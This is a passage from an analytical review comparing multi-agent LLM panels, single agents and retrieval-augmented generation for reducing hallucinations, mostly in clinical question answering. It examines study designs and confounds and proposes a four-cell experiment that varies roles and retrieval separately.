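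For Qwen and Llama, all three group systems produced more contradictions and more fabrications than the single agent. For every model, the group system with the fewest contradictions was different from the one with the fewest fabrications, so no group system was clearly best.

### Errors when the document is supplied

Groups made little difference to how often a claim conflicted with the supplied document. Contradictions between claims in the same answer changed proportionally more. On the questions about discharge notes, the share of claims involved in such contradictions fell from 0.7% to 0.1% for GPT-5.4-mini with the layered system, but rose from 1.5% to 2.9% for Llama. This result deserves less weight than the exam figures because the rates are low and the judge agreed with people least on such contradictions.

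In the search for unsupported statements, the panel's specialized roles also conflict with its rule for accepting findings. Its prompts tell the diagnostician to look for unsupported diagnoses and findings, the pharmacist for unsupported drugs and doses, and the fact-checker for errors in procedures, numbers, names and wording. The moderator must then discard any error that only one of them reported. If only the pharmacist looks closely at doses, its best discoveries are the ones most likely to be discarded, because no other agent will have reported them. A designer who wants specialists to notice different things needs a test for their findings other than agreement, such as the quotations that the Tribunal's auditor checks.

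### More agents

Jang and colleagues also raised the number of agents from three to seven for GPT-5.4-mini and Llama. On the exam questions, the hallucination rate went up in five of six comparisons, by half a percentage point on average. On the discharge notes, it went down in four of six, by 0.2 points on average. Only one of the 12 changes was distinguishable from chance. Jang and colleagues explain the exam result by saying that conferring can't give a model a fact it lacks. That is surely true, but it would explain a lack of improvement, not the slight increase in hallucination, which may be noise.

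If each agent independently makes a certain false claim 30% of the time, at least two of three agents will make it 22% of the time. Among seven agents, at least two will make it 67% of the time and at least four 13% of the time. A bigger panel of independent agents should therefore do much worse if two votes still suffice and noticeably better if the rule requires a majority. But the rate for GPT-5.4-mini's panel only moved from 13.1% to 13.6%, so either the agents mostly made the same errors or the moderator wasn't really counting votes.

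### A different model in the final seat

Changing the aggregator's model had a much larger effect. Jang and colleagues took the saved drafts from the layered system and had a different model write the final answer from them. The table gives the share of claims in the exam answers that a reference contradicted:

| Model that wrote the drafts | GPT-5.4-mini as aggregator | DeepSeek as aggregator | Qwen as aggregator | Llama as aggregator |
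|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama | 4.4% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

When Llama wrote the drafts, using GPT-5.4-mini instead of Llama in the final role cut contradictions from 14.8% to 4.4% and fabrications from 17.7% to 10.6%. In the search for unsupported statements, conflicts with the document fell from 36.3% to 12.5%.

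But GPT-5.4-mini working alone had 4.2% contradictions and 11.0% fabrications, so six calls to Llama followed by one to GPT-5.4-mini produced almost the same rates as a single call to GPT-5.4-mini. Similarly, DeepSeek had 5.6% contradictions alone and Qwen had 9.0%, and neither did better when it read drafts from a weaker model. The aggregator sees the original question, so it may have answered the question itself and taken little from the drafts. The experiment doesn't establish that a good aggregator filters out bad claims.

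A strong model was just as useful for writing the drafts as for writing the final answer. Llama's contradiction rate was 14.0% alone and 3.1% when it combined GPT-5.4-mini's drafts, presumably because it copied them. The rate was high only when weaker models wrote both the drafts and the final answer.

In Wunderlich and colleagues' mixture-of-agents experiment, by contrast, a large model that read a small model's drafts was much less accurate than the large model alone. The two experiments used different models, and Wunderlich and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chosen option, while Jang and colleagues measured the truth of the reasoning. However, a strong model did not benefit from a weaker model's drafts in either experiment.

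### Showing each model its own errors

Jang and colleagues suspected that revision explains why the same arrangement helps GPT-5.4-mini but harms Llama, since every group system includes a step in which a model rewrites text that copies of itself produced. To test this, they took the single agent's answers in which the judge had found errors and asked the same model the same questions again, with a prompt that listed the flagged statements and the type of each error. The table gives the rates before and after, along with the three group systems' average change over all three tasks.

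| Model | Contradictions | Fabrications | Conflicts with the document | Average effect of working in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% → 2.0% | 11.0% → 7.4% | 7.3% → 5.7% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek | 5.6% → 3.8% | 14.7% → 12.3% | 5.0% → 3.6% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen | 9.0% → 7.2% | 14.3% → 14.3% | 6.4% → 6.1% | +1.3 points |
| Llama | 14.0% → 12.6% | 15.8% → 17.0% | 19.0% → 20.2% | +1.7 points |

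GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek improved on all three kinds of error, while Qwen improved only on contradictions. None of Llama's changes was distinguishable from chance. Llama was also the most likely to contradict itself in the rewrite. When Jang and colleagues showed it other kinds of error, it produced 0.16 new pairs of conflicting claims per answer, compared with 0.06 for GPT-5.4-mini.

The four models ranked in the same order for how much they gained from correction and how well they did in groups. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so this match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Jang and colleagues say that it fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Better models may simply be better at both. DeepSeek is also an awkward case, because it made good use of the corrections but its panel still fabricated more.

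The size of the improvements is harder to interpret, because the models would probably have improved somewhat without any list of errors. They rewrote only the flawed answers, and the rest counted as unchanged. Suppose half of a model's answers, at random, have errors in 10% of their claims and the other half have none, for an overall rate of 5%. If the model answers the flawed half again with no feedback, half of those new answers will have no errors, and the overall rate will drop to 2.5%. The size of this effect depends on how many answers the model rewrote, which ranged from 50 of 200 for GPT-5.4-mini to 130 for Llama on the discharge-note questions.

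Unlike the original answers, the rewrites also used sampling without randomness and a prompt that asked for accurate statements. A rerun with the same settings and request for accuracy, but no list of errors, would show how much the list contributed.

The test also differs from a closed-book panel because it gave the model outside information as well as criticism. For each contradicted exam claim, the prompt included the contradicting passage from the human-written explanation or a textbook. For a fabricated claim, the prompt indicated only that no support had been found, and the model could fix the problem by leaving the claim out. On a real panel, the pharmacist's colleagues would first have to notice the 12%, and they would have no textbook passage to show the pharmacist.

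### What the clinical study didn't control

The single agent made one call per question, the panel four and the other two systems at least seven. The increases for Qwen and Llama are therefore stronger evidence against panels, since the groups did worse with several times the computation. The difference in computation also makes the decrease for GPT-5.4-mini less convincing, because one agent that wrote three drafts and kept the claims they shared might have matched the panel's 13.1%. The study did not include that baseline.

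There is also no version of the panel with the role text removed. The debate is the closest comparison because its agents all have the same role. It had a higher rate than the panel on the exam questions for both GPT-5.4-mini and Llama, but it also adds discussion and removes the two-vote rule, and either change could account for the difference.

The study doesn't hold answer length, the number of claims or hedging constant, and it doesn't count omissions. Every model ran with its reasoning mode off. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovers many facts that a model has encoded but otherwise fails to recall, so either a single agent or a panel with reasoning switched on might do better than any of the four systems.

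Each figure comes from a single run of each system. Apart from the change of aggregator, every system used copies of one model, so the results don't show whether a panel of different models would do better.

### Council Mode and its changing evidence

The most favourable results come from *Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sends a question to a council of several leading models from different companies. Another model identifies where their replies agree, where they disagree and what only one of them mentioned, then writes an answer from them. The council members have no specialist roles. A preliminary step lets simple questions skip the council.

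The paper first appeared in April 2026, and its versions report different experiments. An early abstract reports a 35.9% relative reduction in hallucination compared with the best single model, on 1,200 samples from the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, without web access. According to guillermopower's blog post *WHEN ONE MODEL ISN'T ENOUGH (AND YOU KNOW IT)*, another version used newer models and reported a larger reduction. The September 2026 revision, retitled *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), scores long research answers against a checklist and reports no hallucination rate.

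| | Early abstract | Version described by guillermopower | September 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Several leading models | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Final answer written by | A separate consensus model | GLM-5.2 | Grok 4.6, from notes by another call to Grok 4.6 |
| Main test | 1,200 HaluEval samples | 1,200 HaluEval samples | 100 research tasks |
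| Council against best single model | Hallucination rate 35.9% lower | Hallucination rate 7.0% against 12.0% | Checklist score 70.98 against 70.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 7.8 points higher | 88.7% against 81.2% | Not reported |
| Cost | 4.2 times the tokens | 4.17 times the tokens | 2.9 times the output tokens of Claude Opus 5 |

A fall from 12.0% to 7.0% would be more than twice the 2.2-point fall with GPT-5.4-mini's clinical panel. If the rate is the share of samples with a hallucination, the council hallucinated in 84 samples and the best single model in 144. However, the single model cost about a quarter as much, and the published summaries mention no adjustment for length or refusals. Part of the fall could have come from the council declining to answer or hedging more often.

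One experiment helps separate the effect of the extra calls from the effect of mixing models. On a set of reasoning questions that Wu and colleagues compiled themselves, the council of three different models scored 95.4% and the best single model 86.2%. Three copies of one model scored 88.5%, as guillermopower reports. On those figures, repetition accounts for about 2 of the 9 points gained and the mixture of models for the other 7. Till and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from mixing, 1.3% over a team's best member. Their teams voted on short answers with about 40 samples per question, so the single model in their comparison already had the advantage of repetition.

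In 41% of the council's remaining errors, one member had the right answer and the council overruled it. In another 19%, all the members agreed on the same false claim. A system could avoid some of the first kind of error by abstaining when its members disagree. Till and colleagues propose a score for this called consortium entropy, which applies the idea of semantic entropy to answers from several different models. The score would not detect the errors on which all the members agreed.

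### The revised council on research questions

The September revision is a better-documented experiment on a different question. Each task asks for a long answer in a field such as finance, law or medicine, and comes with a checklist averaging 39 requirements. The three members answer from memory. An analyst then makes notes on their claims, disagreements and sources, and a writer composes the final answer from these notes without seeing the members' answers. The members are already instructed to state uncertainty and never to invent citations, so the council isn't being compared with models that were encouraged to guess.

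DeepSeek's Flash model graded every answer without being told which system had written it. The council scored 70.98, Claude Opus 5 alone 70.52, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.81 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.65. The difference between the council and Claude was well within the margin of error, and each won on 49 tasks. The council used nearly three times as many output tokens as Claude alone.

When the same Grok model wrote an answer from the three originals in one call, with no analyst, it scored 69.12, which is 1.87 points lower than with the analyst's notes. That difference may not be due to the notes, because the company running Grok returned two different version labels during the experiment. On the 68 tasks where the labels matched, the simpler method scored 1.69 points higher.

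A higher score on these checklists does not necessarily mean less fabrication. About half of the requirements concern factual accuracy, but most of them reward an answer for including something. A made-up figure lowers the score only if it falls under one of the listed faults. Caution can also lower the score. On a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, the analyst refused to rank two insurers because nobody had compared the wording of their policies. The council scored 1 out of 4 on the requirement for a ranking, while two of its members scored 3.

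The analyst handled another set of doubtful figures by labelling them. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a table of employment by year from memory when asked about New Zealand's steel industry. The analyst told the writer to present the figures as a rough range, not official data, and the final answer did so. The label usefully warns the reader but doesn't make the figures any better supported, and the grader gave the council 3 out of 4 for including them.

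Where the revision is most valuable is in its count of what a group loses, which Jang and colleagues did not measure. Wu and colleagues checked how many requirements the council's answer met according to how many of its members had met them:

| Members that met the requirement | Number of requirements | Met by the council | Met by the single-call method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
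| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The analyst has instructions not to treat agreement as proof that a claim is true, and to keep useful contributions from a single member. Even so, the final answer left out about half of the points that only one member had covered. A strict two-vote rule would aim to remove all such points. Some of the omissions may have been justified, since the grader checked against a list and not against outside sources.

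The council almost never met a requirement that none of its members had met. The same limit appears in the six tasks that depend on finding one specific fact, where the council averaged 44.2, below both GPT-5.6 Sol (46.5) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (47.1).

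## How panels compare with retrieval

If a published study reports how many patients stop taking metformin within a month, a search might find the figure, and the pharmacist agent would not have to guess 12%. How often the search succeeds and why the model would have been wrong without it determine whether retrieval reduces hallucination more than deliberation does.

### How retrieval changes the odds

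Suppose that a model working from memory states a particular fact correctly with probability *k*. With retrieval, the search puts a passage containing the fact into the prompt with probability *s*, and the model then states it correctly with probability *u*. When the search fails, the model is right with probability *w*, which may be lower than *k* because irrelevant passages can distract it. The chance of a correct statement is then

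*su* + (1 − *s*)*w*

These examples assume that the search succeeds 70% of the time. Without retrieval, the model recalls a rare figure only 5% of the time (*k* = 0.05). If retrieval lets it state the figure correctly 95% of the time when the search succeeds (*u* = 0.95) and 3% of the time when the search fails (*w* = 0.03), its overall chance of a correct statement rises to 67%. A panel that needs two of three independent agents to produce the figure would state it 0.7% of the time. For a familiar fact that the model recalls 97% of the time (*k* = 0.97), with *u* = 0.98 and *w* = 0.9, retrieval lowers the chance slightly, to 96%.

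The formula counts only right answers. In the 33% of cases where retrieval doesn't produce the rare figure, the model might abstain or make one up, so the effect on hallucination also depends on which it does.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

A search can miss a relevant passage when users and medical texts describe the same thing in different words. *MAGR-TCM*, which presents a consultation system for traditional Chinese gynaecology, warns that surface keywords can mislead a similarity search and that a single search is poorly suited to questions that need several steps of reasoning.

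*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* says RAG can reduce hallucination but not eliminate it, because the system may select irrelevant, outdated or biased sources. Retrieving an old guideline can do more harm than retrieving none if the model had already learned the current one.

Retrieving more passages makes the system less likely to miss relevant information but gives the model more to misread. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tried 10, 20 and 30 passages per question in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*. They chose 20 because the system sometimes missed relevant discharge instructions with 10, and the prompt sometimes contained redundant or conflicting information with 30.

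A model may add details that aren't in the retrieved passage, even when the passage answers the question. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, give an example about the completion date of the Eiffel Tower. The passage gives the year as 1889, and the model answers correctly but adds the construction time and the numbers of iron parts and rivets, which the passage doesn't mention. These are the figures usually quoted for the tower, so the answer isn't false. With a less famous building, a model that adds details in this way could easily fabricate them.

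### Three clinical comparisons

The clearest success for retrieval comes from radiology, in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 100 simulated questions about the contrast agents that patients receive before some scans. Llama 3.2 11B, a small model that a hospital can run itself, answered them with and without retrieval. Retrieval added four short passages from a collection of 66 to each prompt.

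A radiologist who didn't know which system had written each answer found hallucinations in eight of the plain model's answers and in none of the answers written with retrieval. Hallucination here meant a clinically wrong statement or a missing warning that could change how doctors treat the patient. For a 15-kilogram child, for example, the plain model gave a total dose of 5–10 mL, and the version with retrieval gave 22.5–30 mL. When an order didn't state whether the patient took metformin, the plain model mentioned only the risk of lactic acidosis, while the version with retrieval added a step-by-step protocol.

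The test suited retrieval unusually well because Wada and colleagues had built the collection for this one topic from the main guidelines, and two radiologists had reviewed it. Zero errors in 100 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Three commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no hallucinations without retrieval, so switching to a stronger base model would also have worked.

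Retrieval made no significant difference in a dental study. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 28 true/false questions about which dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. The questions were based on the 2021 American Heart Association guideline, which was also the source searched for retrieval. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without retrieval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored somewhat lower with retrieval.

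Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned the guideline in training, and that the search handled the guideline's tables badly. The scoring may also have contributed, because any answer that expressed uncertainty counted as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing, yet it gave the same answer in all five runs on 96.4% of the questions. It may often have answered that the passages didn't settle the question. If so, retrieval could have made the model less likely to hallucinate while lowering its score.

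The team had also tested the models without retrieval in an earlier study, so the models may have changed in between. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue in a letter about the results, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, that a score reflects the whole system, including the prompt and retrieval settings. The study is therefore better evidence that this particular search didn't help than that retrieval can't help.

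Retrieval is also not the only way to add knowledge. Prabha and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples from one field. They used 450 questions and answers about recovery from surgery to train Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested four versions on 150 other questions. An LLM judge scored hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe):

| Version | Hallucination score | Correct on 120 relevant questions | Average length in words |
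|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2.3 | 85.0% | 562 |
| Retrieval | 1.4 | 91.7% | 113 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.3 | 90.8% | 105 |
| Both | 1.2 | 96.7% | 145 |

The drop from 2.3 probably overstates the effect of the added knowledge. The plain model wrote about five times as much as the version with retrieval, and longer answers tend to contain more errors. It was also the only version without instructions on when to decline. The remaining 30 questions were unrelated to surgery, and the plain model answered all of them when it should have declined. If the judge gave each of those answers a 5, the plain model's average on the relevant questions would be about 1.6.

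Accuracy on the relevant questions is a fairer comparison. Neither retrieval nor fine-tuning alone was significantly more accurate than the plain model on those questions, while the two combined were. But the reference answers came from the same materials as the training examples and the search collection, so an answer that repeated a mistake in those materials would have counted as correct.

Other results are hard to generalise for a similar reason. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy on 488 questions from 52.15% to 65.57%, but the researchers warn that they chose the documents knowing what kinds of questions the test contained. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and reports that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%, compared with 20% to 35% for methods in which a model checks its own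 work. The studies behind the two ranges used different models, questions and definitions, and Basu and Huynh rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality.

### Error rates with search on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for the same model with and without web search. Newer models have since replaced it, but such direct comparisons are rare. The figures for gpt-5-thinking come from two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

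| Test | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search helped most with biographies, where the model made the most errors from memory. The formula predicts this, because a low *k* leaves more room for improvement.

Questions from real users were harder. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong with search available, compared with 12.7% for the older model o3. The two models made similar numbers of correct claims per answer, 7.2 and 7.7, so the newer model didn't lower its error rate just by saying less. The choice of backbone model still matters when search is available.

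### The missing head-to-head test

There seems to be no adequate test of a closed-book panel against a single agent with retrieval. Such a test would use the same underlying model and the same questions for both systems, and count the false claims in their answers. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* that no standard protocol exists for comparing multi-agent systems with single agents in clinical trials. They also list Wada and colleagues' result among the evidence for "agentic AI", although it came from one model with a search step and no panel.

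In separate studies, search cut gpt-5-thinking's error rates by 36% to 73%, and Jang and colleagues' clinical panel cut GPT-5.4-mini's error rate on exam questions by about 14%. These results can't show which method reduces errors more, because the studies used different questions, graders and models.

*Group Deliberation Oriented Multi Agent Conversational Model for Complex Reasoning* (Shi, Qiu and Yu, 2025) reports results for a role-based system and a RAG system in the same table. Both were tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. MetaGPT assigns roles to its agents, and the paper's own system combines roles with retrieval.

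| System | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 62.3% | 2.1 |
| MetaGPT | 70.2% | 4.7 |
| RAG | 71.1% | 3.5 |
| Roles with retrieval | 79.1% | 3.9 |

The experiment can't show that roles work almost as well as retrieval, or that combining the two works better than either alone, because the systems differ in too many ways. Shi and colleagues don't report which backbones MetaGPT and RAG used, and they trained their own system on the task with reinforcement learning. They also extracted the accompanying documents along with each question. If MetaGPT received those documents, it wasn't working closed-book. Without a significance test, a gap of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance.

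Accuracy here also means an exact match with the reference answer, so it ignores invented details and doesn't separate abstentions from made-up answers.

Shi and colleagues tested their system without retrieval. This comparison could have been more informative because everything else could stay the same, but the only result they give in the text is that consistency fell by 12.2%. Consistency measures whether five runs produce the same answer, so a system can score well while repeating a false answer.

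*Remember and Reweight* (2026) makes a different, better-controlled comparison, giving a debating group and a single agent the same number of examples from the same collection of previously answered questions. Averaged over two small models and two sets of questions, the single agent scored 59.9% without the examples and 62.0% with them, while the debating group scored 66.3% with them. The group therefore scored 4.3 points higher when both systems could retrieve, but it also used its examples to decide how much weight to give each agent's answer. The experiment didn't test debate without the collection, so it doesn't show whether a group without retrieval would beat a single agent with it.

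### Which errors each method can fix

The better method probably depends on the kind of error. In their survey, Li and colleagues separate knowledge-based hallucinations, where a claim lacks factual support or the model fails to use relevant information, from logic-based ones, where the reasoning is faulty. They match the former with retrieval and the latter with better reasoning. For choosing between a panel and retrieval, it helps to divide the errors a little further:

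| Cause of the error | What a closed-book panel can do | What retrieval can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact, or the fact has changed | Drop guesses that the agents don't share | Supply the fact, if the collection contains it |
| The model holds the fact but fails to use it | Recover it, if an agent recalls or recognises it | Remind the model, at some risk of distracting it |
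| The model misreads a source already in the prompt | Read the source again | Very little, unless the source is incomplete |

Retrieval has a clear advantage for rare or recent facts. In Rewthamrongsris and colleagues' earlier study, GPT-4o sometimes cited the 2007 heart guideline even though a 2021 version had replaced it. A panel of GPT-4o copies might well have agreed on the old advice, because it had circulated for 14 years. Every model in the study identified the 2021 version as current when given the new guideline to search.

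Retrieval's advantage is less clear when the model already holds the fact. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite earlier work in which smaller models gained from retrieval, while larger ones often gained nothing or did worse on common questions. In another study they cite, adding passages from a leading medical textbook changed accuracy by between −10.3 and +1.9 points, depending on the model. A panel could avoid the distraction of retrieved passages, but so could a single agent that reasons for longer, which already recovers many facts the model holds but would otherwise not use.

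If the source is already in the prompt, as with a patient's discharge notes, searching for more documents doesn't address the problem. In Jang and colleagues' study, groups of agents made little difference to how often claims conflicted with the notes, even though a panel ought to be most useful when its agents have a source to check claims against. Checking quotations, as Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal does, may be more useful than adding agents.

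A question can involve more than one of these problems. To recommend a dose for a diabetic patient with kidney disease, a model might need a recent guideline, a fact about the drug that it learned in training, and a number from the patient's notes. Retrieving the guideline wouldn't prevent the model from misreading the number.

### Cost and delay

Retrieval usually adds one search and a longer prompt, while a panel generates several answers. In Wada and colleagues' test, the average response took 1.31 seconds without retrieval and 2.58 seconds with it. If each call in a panel also took 1.31 seconds, three specialists working at the same time, followed by a moderator, would take about 2.6 seconds, almost the same as retrieval, but would generate four answers instead of one. A debate with three drafts, three revisions and an aggregator would take at least 3.9 seconds and generate seven answers.

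Long passages can cancel this advantage. Wada and colleagues' passages averaged 337 characters, so four of them added only a few paragraphs. Prabha and colleagues used 20 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, which could add about 41,000 tokens to every question. Three closed-book specialists might well use fewer tokens.

Retrieval also needs upkeep, separate from the work of generating each answer. Someone has to choose the documents, remove outdated ones and check that the search finds what it should. Prabha and colleagues used about 360 pages to cover postoperative care alone. A closed-book panel avoids this work, but its knowledge can't be newer than its backbone model's.

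The choice of backbone model can affect response time more than using a panel or retrieval does. In the dental study, where every model used retrieval, GPT-4o took 2.1 seconds per question and DeepSeek Reasoner took 42.7.

### Panels that retrieve

A system can combine panels with retrieval. Salehi and colleagues describe a radiology system with six agents. One searches the literature, another summarises what it finds, and three write separate answers from the summaries. The last agent picks the best answer or, if none is good enough, starts again with a better search. Each agent has a task with a visible product, which seems more useful than telling several copies of a model to be different experts. But all three answers depend on the same summaries, so if the summariser changes 2% to 12%, all three may repeat the error.

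Letting the agents search for themselves could reduce that problem. *Tool-MAD* (2026) contrasts an earlier system, which retrieved evidence once before the debate, with its own, in which agents use different search tools and can look for new evidence during the debate. An agent that doubts the 12% could then search for that figure. This requires more searches and more text to read, and an agent can also look for a passage that seems to support its guess.

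A system that retrieves evidence still has to check claims against it properly. Shi and colleagues' verifying agent accepts a claim whose numerical representation of meaning is close enough to those of the retrieved passages. This measures whether the claim and the evidence concern the same subject. "About 12% of patients stop taking metformin within a month" would probably score as almost identical to the same sentence with "2%", although the two contradict each other.

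Jia and colleagues provide the best measurements of what dividing up the work adds to retrieval. Every system that used evidence had the same pool of passages for each question, so differences between search engines couldn't affect the results. They counted the share of answers with at least one claim that the passages didn't support. With Qwen3-8B as the backbone, the shares were:

| System | Answers with an unsupported claim |
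|---|---|
| No retrieval | 76% |
| Plain RAG | 51% |
| Self-RAG, one model that critiques its own use of evidence | 34% |
| Four earlier multi-agent RAG systems | 32% to 40% |
| Jia and colleagues' three-agent system | 21% |

The figure for the model without retrieval is too harsh as a measure of false claims, because it was scored against passages it had never seen. The comparison among the systems with retrieval is more informative. Self-RAG did about as well as the multi-agent systems, which suggests that a single model can get much of the benefit by checking its own use of evidence. (Its 34.42% is identical to its recall score on the same test, which may be a copying error, but it also did about as well as those systems with two other backbones.)

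Jia and colleagues' system has a query planner, an evidence selector and an answer writer. The strongest earlier system also trained its agents together, but rewarded them only for matching the reference answer. Jia and colleagues added a penalty whenever the model's internal activity resembled the pattern it shows when giving false answers. The share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 32% to 21%, probably more because of the training than because of the three roles.

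Deliberation can also happen before a user asks a question. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) uses debates to produce training examples in which a model's memory conflicts with retrieved documents. A single model trained on these examples then answers alone, so users don't have to wait for a debate. This division of labour seems sensible, because retrieval creates the problem of choosing between a document and the model's memory and can't solve it by itself.

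Adding a search tool to a panel doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. The Tribunal did slightly worse than a single judge when both worked from retrieved web pages.

### A test with four cells

An experiment that varies roles and retrieval separately could measure what each contributes. It needs four versions of the same system:

| | No retrieval | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| No roles | A | C |
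| Specialist roles | B | D |

A and C would be panels that differ only in whether they include the role text. Also testing a single agent that makes one call with retrieval would show whether the cheapest practical alternative does as well.

Comparing B with C would show whether a closed-book panel can replace retrieval. The other comparisons would help explain why. The table gives some possible patterns, with invented hallucination rates:

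| A | B | C | D | What the pattern would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | Retrieval helps and roles don't |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 10% | Roles fix some errors, but retrieval fixes the same ones |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 6% | Roles and retrieval fix different errors |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | Roles help agents use evidence, but not recall facts |
| 20% | 16% | 20% | 16% | Roles help, and the search adds nothing useful |

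(A − B) − (C − D) measures how much the benefit of roles depends on retrieval. It is 4 points in the second row, where retrieval makes roles redundant, and −4 points in the fourth, where roles help only with retrieval. It is zero in the other rows. Estimating it as precisely as a difference between two cells takes about twice as many questions, if the errors in the four cells are independent.

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues tested GPT-4o under nearly the same four conditions, but with a single agent given a role prompt ("You are an experienced dentist") instead of a panel. Accuracy was 78.6% with neither role nor retrieval, 80.0% with the role alone, 78.6% with retrieval alone and 84.3% with both. The role seems to have helped more when combined with retrieval, adding 5.7 points compared with 1.4 without it. But the test had only 28 questions, so the difference between those gains amounts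 to about one question.

*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design without roles. Seven open models had to use a description of a seizure's symptoms to infer which part of the brain it began in. The researchers compared self-consistency over five samples with a version that also retrieved three similar cases, with their answers, and shuffled the list of brain regions. The combined version scored higher with six of the seven models, but the improvement was clear for only four, and for only one on a stricter test. A four-cell study of panels should therefore include several backbone models.

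Yuan and colleagues also checked whether retrieval was just looking up the answers. A program that copied the label of the most similar case, without using a language model, scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score fell to 50.4 when the researchers excluded cases with identical descriptions, and to 49.0 when they excluded cases from the same publication. A study of panels needs the same check, because a collection that contains the test questions would make retrieval look better than it would be in use.

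All the agents in C and D should receive the same passages, as in Jia and colleagues' experiment. If each specialist ran its own search, the panel might do better only because it had seen more evidence. The graders should use sources outside the search collection. Otherwise, a system that repeats a mistake from an outdated guideline will look accurate.

Finally, the researchers should sort the questions beforehand by whether the backbone model holds the relevant fact, as Simhi and colleagues did, and add a separate set of questions that supply a source in the prompt. Averaging across the different kinds of question could hide opposite effects. If retrieval cut hallucination by 10 points on facts the model lacks and raised it by 10 points on facts it holds, a test with equal numbers of each would show no overall effect.
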